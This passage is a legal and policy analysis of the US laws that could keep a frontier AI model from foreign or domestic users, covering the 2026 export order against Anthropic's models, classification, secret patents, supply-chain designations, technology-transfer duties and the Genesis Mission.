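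Officials can defend both policies. A country can sell its ordinary products eagerly and refuse its most dangerous ones, as the United States did with the F-35 and the F-22. The trouble is that customers for AI buy a continuing service. Let a be the yearly value of an American model to a foreign buyer over the best alternative it can run itself, q the chance in any year that Washington cuts the service off, and d the damage if it does. Leaving aside other costs, the buyer gains from choosing the American model if

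a > q × d.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the American model is worth an extra $10 million a year and a sudden cut-off would cost $50 million. The buyer should choose it as long as the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 20%. A backup contract that reduces the damage to $20 million raises that limit to 50%. This is probably why firms bought backups after June and kept their American suppliers. A cheap fallback can also help American exporters by making their customers less afraid that Washington will cut them off.

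The June order raised buyers' estimate of q for every American model, including models that nobody thought dangerous. Refusing to release a new model has a weaker effect, because no customer has built anything on it. A government that wanted to keep exporting might therefore withhold its best model from the start and promise never to withdraw the models it had sold. That promise would reassure buyers only if it bound Washington, and a binding promise would remove the power Washington used against Fable. If officials then discovered a danger late, they would have to tolerate it or break the promise.

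Export promotion also gives advocates of release an argument inside the government. If the purpose is to keep allies from turning to Chinese suppliers, each refusal can seem to help Huawei or DeepSeek. Officials whose job is to increase sales can argue this without disputing that the model is dangerous. The companies on the list can argue it too, and the department that decides on licences would help them.

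An ally that has already bought American chips, data centres and software, however, would find it expensive to leave, so Washington can refuse it frontier AI more safely than it could refuse a new customer. Recent European decisions offer some support for this. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, in the last week of June, while the export order was still in force. They evidently did not think losing Mythos was reason enough to give up a place in the chip supply chain.

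That bargain may not last, because the United States also depends on its allies. Dutch companies make the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Germany, Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. The German Marshall Fund argued that no export controls on frontier AI can work without these countries. None of them publicly threatened to withhold supplies in 2026, but they would have more reason to do so if a state-held model gave American industry a large and lasting advantage.

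## Laws that can keep a model secret, and where they stop

Foreign governments could only bargain over the refusals of 2026, but an American firm could also sue, and one did in June. The strength of a refusal at home therefore depends partly on the law behind it. American secrecy law mostly covers information that the government owns or has paid for, so it suits a state-held model. To hold back a company's model, officials have to use laws on exports, patents and military supply, which Congress wrote for other purposes.

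### Classification

Most official secrets are classified under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. It lets the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they appoint classify information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security. Information is labeled Secret if that damage would be serious and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave.

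Scientific and technological matters relating to national security can be classified, so a government project could classify its weights as soon as it had them, even if contractors had done the training. After that, only people with a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know could have access to them. Anyone who leaked the weights would risk prison under the Espionage Act of 1917.

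Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify a private company's research, however dangerous, only if the government owns or controls it, usually through a contract. The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. A firm that suspected officials of protecting a favoured contractor could cite the ban on restraining competition, but it could not sue, because the order gives outsiders no rights they can enforce in court.

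Anyone may ask an agency to review a classified document for declassification and may appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. The panel has released at least part of most documents it has considered, though these were mostly old records, not working technology. Freedom-of-information requests fall under a separate statute. Requesters have little constitutional basis for demanding access. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance, and in *McBurney v. Young* (2013) it found no general constitutional right to information the government holds.

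A government can classify how something works and still let the public use it. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls with a classified algorithm called Skipjack. Buyers could use the chip, but it was designed to resist attempts to extract the algorithm. Hosted access to a classified model would work similarly. Few people wanted Clipper, largely because the government kept a way to decode the calls, and the NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998.

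Classification protects the government from lawsuits when it refuses to release a model, but does little to stop it from deciding later to release it. The classification rules come from an executive order that any president can rewrite, and the president can declassify a model without asking Congress.

### Restricted data and the hydrogen-bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further than the executive order because its rules on "restricted data" also bind private people. Restricted data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on making bomb material and on using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody works it out, even at home with public sources. The president also has somewhat less freedom to release it, because the Energy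 Department decides, jointly with the Defense Department where the data mainly concern weapons, and the president steps in if the two disagree.

The Act would apply to a model's answer that explained how to build a bomb. It does not cover a general model's hacking or biological skills, however dangerous they are, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. If Congress passed one, an AI company's own research could become secret without any contract.

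The government tested how far the law reached in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a former Air Force pilot, had written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works, using public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The Energy Department said the article contained restricted data, and in March 1979 Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, barred the magazine from printing it. He wrote that a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

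While the magazine appealed, an investigator found reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified the reports by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, that revealed much of what Morland had worked out. The government dropped the case the next day, and the article appeared in the November issue.

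Warren's ban lasted just over six months. Because the government withdrew, no appeals court decided whether it may suppress information that private people discover for themselves. The ruling is therefore weak support for a similar ban on AI research. Warren relied on a statute written for nuclear secrets and on the danger of one particular weapon, and a judge might not treat a method for training models the same way.

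### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. Defence agencies may inspect them, and if an agency head concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office has to order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. The inventor may appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and be imprisoned for up to two years.

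Patent office figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, show 6,057 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2022. The total had been rising slowly for years and is probably a little higher now. Most orders cover inventions the government helped pay for, but some apply to private inventors.

In 1978 the NSA had the patent office impose a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. His university protested publicly, and the patent office withdrew the order within about two months.

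The Act would do little to keep a frontier model secret, because developers guard their weights as trade secrets and do not submit them to the patent office. An order could cover a new training method, but only if its inventor applied for a patent, and it would not bind a foreign laboratory that found the method independently.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly helps the government get things from companies. Under it, the president can make firms accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. President Trump used it in 2020 to have General Motors make ventilators. In October 2023, President Biden used its information-gathering powers to require developers to report on their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order on returning to office.

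In February 2026 Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the Act to make Anthropic remove its safeguards. Invoking it would have forced the company to release more of its model's abilities to the government.

Officials could also try to use the Act to withhold a model by ordering its developer to reserve nearly all its computing power for defence work, leaving too little to serve the public. But the Act lets the president control the distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Computing power might meet these conditions, but a model's danger is not one of them, and courts would probably notice if the reserved machines stood idle.

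The Act no longer lets the president seize property, because Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not take over the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A government that wanted to hold a company's weights would therefore need a new statute or the company's agreement, and under the Constitution it would have to pay.

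### What Lutnick's letter relied on

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on exports of items with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually publishes a list of items and the destinations for which exporters need a licence. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public comment. In August 2022 BIS used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of its most advanced chips to China.

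Congress exempted the department's decisions under the 2018 Act from most of the court review that other agencies face. A company that sues must argue, roughly, that the department violated the Constitution or went beyond what the statute allows. The maximum criminal penalty under the Act is twenty years in prison. The order of 12 June 2026 threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

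Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick claimed in the letter. The first, from the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, from the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

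Neither power clearly fits the order. The 2018 Act describes a process for identifying emerging technologies that involves other agencies and public comment. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four House members asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what entitled it to skip it. The second power concerns a handful of countries, but the order covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for imposing a worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

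Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), which appeared before the letter became public, wrongly assumed that the department was using its power over weapons of mass destruction, as it often had with chips. Its more general judgement, that the tool was familiar but nobody had used it so broadly, has held up better. It also suggested that an administration unwilling to make general safety rules for AI might have only private, one-off directives to use.

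Some export lawyers thought the order reasonable. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argued that controls have always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. That approach is sensible if access to the model was an export at all.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

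The regulations cover shipments abroad and also "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology or source code to foreigners inside the United States. Giving a foreign engineer the weights would very likely qualify. The regulations are harder to apply to a customer in Toronto who queries the model while its weights stay on a server in the United States.

The department's record weighs against calling remote access an export. Mayer Brown listed three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the bureau's rules as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

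Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal basis plausible three days after the order, before he could read the letter. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he considered the weights the most straightforward item to control. But a control on weights would affect hardly anyone except Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. He doubted that remote use was an export, and suggested that the model's answers could instead be the controlled item. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and an answer that helped build a cyberweapon might meet that definition.

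*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a post on the Harvard Law Review's blog published after the letter, was more sceptical. The department had named the models themselves but had not mentioned their answers or said which controlled items they might help someone build. In 2016 BIS had written that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. The post expected the government to argue that foreigners could distill the model, which would make access equivalent to a transfer. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled people can sometimes recover the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release.

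The comparison works well for foreigners in the United States but less well for those abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. Even so, a model's answer is not a copy of the program. The blog's reading of the letter seems right, and Rozenshtein's theory may be more useful for a future order than for this one. Since 2022 American rules have controlled technology for developing "intrusion software" (roughly, software that gets past a computer's defences). An order limited to answers containing such technology would have a stronger legal basis. It would also be much narrower, since the same rules exempt information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. Much of what the Amazon researchers got from Fable might fall within that exemption.

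Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, thought the letter might not restrict chatbot access, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. He said export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". Anthropic could have read the letter his way and kept Fable running, but it would have risked criminal penalties if that reading was wrong.

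Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada and a customer of Anthropic, sued the US government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable, which it called integral to its platform. It also argued that no existing export category covers access to models in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped the suit after the department withdrew the order. So no judge has decided whether using a hosted model is an export, and officials could treat it as one again.

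They also learned from the partial exemption of 26 June that they could lift a ban selectively. An annex to the letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted, listed the exempt organisations. According to Mayer Brown, the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Such an annex can evidently serve as a list of approved users for a private company's model.

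The department could have used a more standard procedure. Mayer Brown pointed to 0Y521, a temporary category in the export list that BIS can use for newly worrying technology. Publishing technical limits there would at least have let other developers know whether their models were covered. The Harvard blog also considered emergency economic powers but found them a weaker legal basis, because Congress has barred the president from using them against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

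Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asked what should trigger a control. Officials could restrict a model only when it gives an adversary something new, or whenever it has a sensitive ability, even if other models offer it too. The first test keeps controls rare but requires people who know what every rival model can do. The second is easier to apply but could cover nearly every frontier model. The 2018 Act leans towards the first, since its process must consider what foreign countries are developing and whether a control would work. The "is informed" power has no such requirement, which is probably part of its appeal when officials want to act quickly.

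By November BIS was moving to regulate remote access. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) discusses a new Commerce Department rule restricting China's remote use of advanced computing. Renting chips differs from querying a model, but a government lawyer defending another order like June's would probably cite the rule. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the fight in Congress at the end of the year was over stricter controls on chip sales. Rozenshtein had argued that Congress should write the standards if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off.

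### Published code and free speech

The export regulations do not cover technology or software that its owner has published. The Harvard blog argued that this gave Anthropic a plausible defence, because Fable was widely available. That seems too generous, since the public could subscribe to Fable but not download it. The exception fits open weights far better. The Biden administration's short-lived rule on model weights, which BIS dropped in May 2025, did not restrict open weights.

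BIS can withdraw the exception. In December 1996 the Commerce Department took over most controls on commercial encryption and began requiring a licence for encryption source code, even if it was already public, unless it was printed on paper. Supporters of the encryption program PGP therefore published its code as books, which volunteers in Europe scanned and turned back into software. BIS could write a similar rule for open weights, but it would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

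Daniel Bernstein brought the best-known test of that guarantee. As a graduate student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995 and won before a trial judge. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence.

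The victory lost its legal force on 30 September 1999, when the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Two weeks earlier the government had announced that it would relax the rules, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein then challenged the new rules, and a judge dismissed his case in 2003, largely because the government showed no sign of prosecuting him. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the export rules.

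People on both sides of the 2026 dispute have cited this history. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that backed Bernstein's suit, wrote that the cases helped establish that code is speech and that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns. Hoefer wrote that the 1990s disputes settled that governments can control intangible code. *Junger* supports the first claim and is consistent with the second. Neither *Bernstein* nor *Junger* produced a lasting ruling that an export licence for software is unconstitutional.

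The argument would also be harder to make for a model, because programmers can read source code but nobody can read weights. A better case might rest on the users, because the Supreme Court has long protected an American's right to receive information, including foreign propaganda sent by post. Foreigners abroad have a weak claim, since the Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating overseas have no First Amendment rights. None of this helps someone who wants a model the government owns, because the government can refuse to share its own software without silencing anyone else.

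Industry pressure and foreign competition did more than the courts to end the encryption controls. For years American firms could freely export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work as a 40-bit one. In July 1998 the EFF found a 56-bit key in less than three days, with a machine that cost under $250,000.

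Foreign buyers had alternatives to breakable American encryption. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let firms export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single review, and let people post source code online after notifying the government. It kept the bans on exports to embargoed countries.

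### The Pentagon's supply-chain designations

The government's dispute with Anthropic over military use depended on a different kind of law, on what the state may refuse to buy. The Pentagon issued two supply-chain designations under separate statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation for good, along with Hegseth's instruction that defence contractors stop all business with Anthropic. She found that the department had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process, according to Harris and Cho.

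The other designation survived four weeks later in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency exclude a supplier if that is necessary to protect national security and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. It defines supply chain risk as the chance that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt it.

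Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for two of the three judges, found that Anthropic's restrictions qualified. Anthropic trains limits into Claude that had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Katsas disagreed with Lin on free speech. In his view, the department excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

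Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had been thinking of sabotage by foreign adversaries, not of an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) noted that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government's version of Claude once it was in use. The majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates.

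The ruling makes it easier for the state to reject a private model, and possibly to push companies towards its preferred terms. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warned that the government could now use the power against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants to do. But the ruling gives officials no way to keep a model from the public. The surviving designation covers only defence systems and contract work.

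The two disputes also exposed developers to opposite objections. The Pentagon treated Claude's limits as a security risk because they might hold, while Commerce officials in June saw a security risk in the possibility that Fable's limits would fail.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. On 18 November, the administration argued against a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

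### Leaks, rediscovery and ownership

Secrecy laws punish the person who leaks, but they do little to recover what was leaked. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. It left open whether a more dangerous secret might justify a ban on publication, and the weights of a model that could attack power grids would make a stronger case for one. But an American court order would not reach a server in another country.

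A company can at least try to use copyright against a leak. When somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers, the company sent copyright complaints to websites, but copies kept circulating. It is unsettled whether weights can be copyrighted. The question would hardly matter within the United States if federal employees had trained the model, because American law gives no copyright to works they produce in their jobs. A government project could avoid this by having contractors train the model and then acquiring any copyright they hold.

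Secrecy laws are even weaker against people who make the same discovery independently. In the early 1970s mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it classified until 1997, but American academics worked out the same idea and published it in 1976, and it became a foundation of internet commerce. AI researchers share many more of their methods than cryptographers did then, so others would probably rediscover a classified AI advance sooner.

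A government that owns its model may decline to offer it without relying on any secrecy statute (first row of the table), subject to the laws that push government research out to industry.

| Tool | Weights a state owns | Weights a company owns | Hosted access by citizens | Hosted access by foreigners | Published research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | State can refuse everyone | Company decides | Owner decides | Owner decides | None |
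| Classification | Covers them fully | Only if the government controls them or had them made | State's model only | State's model only | Cannot cover private work |
| Restricted data | Nuclear data only | Nuclear data only | Answers that reveal nuclear data | Answers that reveal nuclear data | Nuclear data, untested on appeal |
| Invention secrecy | Patent applications only | Patent applications only | None | None | None after publication |
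| Export control | Transfers to foreigners | Transfers to foreigners | None in law, though the June order cut them off | Disputed | Exempt at present |
| Defense Production Act | Not needed | Can compel supply, not secrecy | Indirectly, by diverting computing power | Indirectly, by diverting computing power | None |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Not needed | Keeps the product out of government systems | None outside government work | None outside government work | None |

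## Laws that push government research out to industry

A government that owns an AI model can refuse to share it, but since 1980 American law has required agencies to pass on what they pay to develop. Federally funded research is usually released, and officials who want to withhold a result need an exception. They could easily find one for a dangerous model, but the exception would be harder to use if private companies had contributed their own chips and engineers.

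### Four duties to share

By the late 1970s the government owned about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5% of them. Many in Congress took this as a sign that federal research was going to waste. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg later argued that the figure was misleading because it included many military inventions whose makers could have kept the patents but chose not to.

The first law to follow was the *Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980*, in which the U.S. Congress found that useful developments from federal laboratories "should be made accessible" to industry and to state and local governments. The amended text in the U.S. Code (2021) names computer software among those developments. Under the Code's *Utilization of Federal technology*, the government must "ensure the full use of the results" of federal research spending, and to that end it "shall strive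 where appropriate" to transfer technology to states and private firms. The Act also makes transfer part of every laboratory scientist's job and requires directors to count it in promotions.

The Bayh-Dole Act followed in December 1980. It lets universities, other nonprofits and small businesses "elect to retain title" to inventions they make with federal money, and a 1983 presidential memorandum encouraged agencies to treat larger companies the same way. The government keeps a free licence for its own use and "march-in" rights, which let an agency make the owner license an invention to others if, for example, the owner is doing nothing with it or leaving a health or safety need unmet. No agency used these rights in the Act's first four decades. The National Institutes of Health turned down petitions over drug prices, including one about the prostate cancer drug Xtandi in 2023. Bayh-Dole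 therefore usually moves an invention out of government by giving title to the organisation that made it, which then has a reason to sell it.

The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 created the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. A laboratory can give a partner "personnel, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property, or other resources", but no money. The partner can also choose an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to inventions by the laboratory's staff. Government scientists get a share of the royalties, at least 15% after the first $2,000 a year. Congress extended CRADAs to laboratories run by contractors in 1989, and federal laboratories now have thousands in force.

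The Space Act of 1958 has the strongest wording. It requires NASA to provide for the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination of information" about its activities and their results. The duty applies only to NASA, and it too is qualified by the word "appropriate".

### Contractors who run the laboratories

Much of this research happens in federally funded research and development centers. A university, nonprofit or company runs each center under a long-term contract, to meet a research need that the government could not meet as well with its own staff or ordinary suppliers. The centers get unusual access to official and commercial secrets, and in exchange they may not compete with private firms for federal work. There are about forty, including 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. For example, Triad National Security, owned by the University of California, Texas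 A&M and the research nonprofit Battelle, runs Los Alamos.

Scientists at a contractor-run national laboratory are the contractor's employees, not civil servants. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, the contractor can own their inventions, and their code can be copyrighted. The operating contract normally makes technology transfer one of the laboratory's tasks. A government AI project housed in such a laboratory would start under these arrangements unless officials changed them.

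### The exceptions and who uses them

Classification is the broadest exception to technology transfer laws, which do not require an agency to give classified work to people without clearances. In 2017, one of the last years with a published count, government officials made a little under 60,000 original decisions to classify information.

A narrower exception in Bayh-Dole covers contractors that run Energy Department facilities mainly for nuclear weapons or naval reactors. The department can deny them title to inventions from those two programmes. This mainly affects Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and the naval reactor laboratories, and their other research follows the usual rule. A general AI model would not qualify just because staff at Los Alamos trained it, though officials could try to bring it under the exception by paying for it from the weapons budget. Intelligence agencies have a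 similar exception to protect the security of their activities.

An agency can also withhold title in "exceptional circumstances". The Energy Department invoked this exception in 2021 for nearly all of its science and energy research at once, so it can evidently be applied broadly. The department's purpose was to make inventors manufacture in the United States, not to keep the research secret.

Partners in joint research routinely use a fourth exception. An agency can protect data from a joint research agreement (CRADA) for up to five years, even from freedom-of-information requests, if a company would treat that kind of information as a trade secret. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the frontier by four months, so five years of protection would be about fifteen times as long as the lead.

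Export control can override even NASA's duty to share its research. In March 2013, after a congressman complained about Chinese access to that research, NASA took its public database of technical reports offline and spent weeks checking it for controlled information. At Los Alamos, the same rules have led to a lasting compromise. The laboratory writes MCNP, a program that simulates how neutrons travel through matter. Reactor designers and hospital physicists use it, but weapon designers could too. A center at Oak Ridge vets applicants and licenses the program to individuals, so the laboratory meets its duty to share without posting the code publicly.

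### A model trained at a national laboratory

Suppose a university-led contractor runs a national laboratory that trains a frontier model. A chip maker lends the hardware under a CRADA, and an AI company sends fifty engineers.

The contractor can claim the inventions of its own staff. The partners keep what their engineers invent, and staff from both sides share ownership of joint inventions. If the contractor were a large for-profit company, older energy laws would give the government title to its inventions unless the department waived it, which it often does. The contractor can claim copyright in its code with the department's permission.

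The weights fit none of these categories well. They are not an invention, and nobody has settled whether copyright covers them, so the agreement has to say who owns them. If the agreement gives the AI company a copy, or if the training runs on machines the company controls, the state is no longer the only holder of the model.

Only the partners would have a firm claim to a licence, because they bargained for one. A rival firm could petition the government to use its march-in rights, but those cover patented inventions, not model weights. The government's own licence matters because it also lets other agencies and their contractors use the inventions.

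| Product of the project | Owner under the ordinary rules | Who else has a claim | What officials must do to keep it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions by laboratory staff | The contractor | Partners, through their option; rival firms, through march-in | Invoke an exception before signing, or classify the work and put secrecy orders on patent applications |
| Inventions by partners' staff | The partners | The government, for its own use | Make the joint work classified from the start |
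| Training code | Whoever wrote it | The government, under its licence | Refuse permission to publish, or classify it |
| Weights | Whoever the agreement names | Partners, if it promises them a copy or access | Keep every copy on government machines, and classify them |
| Scientific papers | Their authors | Readers, once published | Review drafts before publication |

Almost all of these steps are easier to take before the partners sign, because afterwards officials would be taking back something that a company had counted on when it lent its chips.

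### Asking for the weights under the Freedom of Information Act

Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency has to release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Danger to the public is not itself an exemption. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy refused to release maps showing the possible effects of explosions at a base in Puget Sound. The Supreme Court held that the exemption the Navy had used covered only personnel matters. Officials with a dangerous but unclassified model would therefore need another ground for refusing to release it.

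A requester would first have to show that the weights are an agency record, meaning the agency created or obtained them and controls them. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private grantee's data are not agency records if the agency never obtained them. Weights at national laboratories are more open to requests, because Energy Department regulations make a contractor's records available when the contract makes them government property.

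In *Gilmore v. Department of Energy* (1998), a federal judge in California ruled that videoconferencing software from Sandia was not an agency record under the Freedom of Information Act, because the department had only a licence to use it and the program revealed nothing about how the department worked. In 1993, a judge in Washington had treated software as a record where it was closely bound up with an agency's data. Model weights hold much of what was in their training data, so a requester would probably rely on the 1993 ruling. No court seems to have ruled on weights.

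If a requester won that point, the agency could still refuse because the model was classified, was protected by the CRADA, or contained a partner's trade secrets. Under the 2009 order on classification, officials may classify information even after somebody has requested it, provided a senior official takes part and they consider each document separately. A request for the weights would therefore be more likely to speed up their classification than to get them released.

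### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025, is the nearest thing to a state AI programme in the United States. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. It directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform and to provide models for particular sciences, but did not call for a general-purpose frontier model. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), the mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade.

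The order asked for standard agreements with outside partners, including cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), and for clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation. It also required strict vetting of users and compliance with classification and export rules. The department's annual report must cover, among other things, how far results have reached the market.

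Congress had already written a firmer duty to release into the budget law of July 2025. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025) provided $150 million to curate the department's data and start "self-improving" AI models for science and engineering. These models "shall be provided to the scientific community" through cloud services to speed up work on new energy technologies. The duty has no "where appropriate" qualifier, but hosted access for scientists would satisfy it, and the section does not mention publishing weights.

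The Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) then asked companies which ownership rights would "enable, not hinder, innovation" and invited them to suggest new wording for the department's standard patent and data terms. It also floated a rule that new models should be released first in the United States and then to allies.

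The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contain patent terms similar to Bayh-Dole's, including march-in rights, even though Bayh-Dole does not apply automatically to these agreements. An "other transaction" is a contract that falls outside the usual rules for grants and procurement. The samples define an "AI artifact" to include a model's weights, and leave the project's partners to divide the rights among themselves.

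The samples include two sets of data terms. Under the open set, the government gets unlimited rights in everything the team delivers, including the right to publish it. Under the proprietary set, a company can protect its data and model for a period the department agrees to, after which the government gets the same unlimited rights. Once the government had those rights, officials would be allowed, but not required, to release what they had received.

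For two years after a project ends, the proprietary terms also require a company to get permission before giving its unpublished results to a foreign-controlled firm, even a British or Canadian one. This restriction does not apply to a free licence to the general public. Ordinary export law still applies, but it mostly exempts published software. A company that wanted foreign users quickly might therefore find it easier to release its model free to everyone, including users in China, than to license it to a single Canadian firm.

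Under the samples, results are open by default. The department states in them that it does not expect classified results. A team that thinks it has produced some must send them in by registered mail and restrict access for up to 30 days after they arrive, or 90 days for certain nuclear information. If the department has not answered by then, the team has "no further obligation to restrict access". The department may still review the work at any time, but it could not recall weights that the team had published on day 31. The samples also cite a 1995 order on classification that President Obama replaced in 2009, which suggests that this part received little attention.

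### What Genesis has released so far

Many researchers and companies have joined the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 projects. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, the 278 awards announced in July involved 342 institutions. The platform gives participants access to commercial frontier models and the laboratories' own tools through a single sign-on. The demonstration video describes the process as "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working".

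The government itself has published less. In October it released Genesis Agent Skills, a free package of guidance and workflows for AI coding tools. Executive Gov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) described the package as the first set of resources from two of the mission's main programmes.

The first model is to be Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific computing. Arcee AI (2026), a small American developer, is to obtain the computing power, train the model and release the weights. The laboratories supply data, tasks and expert judgement, but only after the material passes the department's release review. Checking the material at that point is sensible because the weights will be public. The contributor portal, which the Department of Energy (2026) runs through Argonne National Laboratory, listed 14 September as the delivery date for some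 of the first training material. Arcee does not appear to have released the weights by early December.

Jamison (2026) wrote in *The Genesis Mission* that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, would concentrate on classified AI development as its part of the mission. The programme therefore includes one model that its makers intend to publish and others that they presumably never will, and this was decided before training began.

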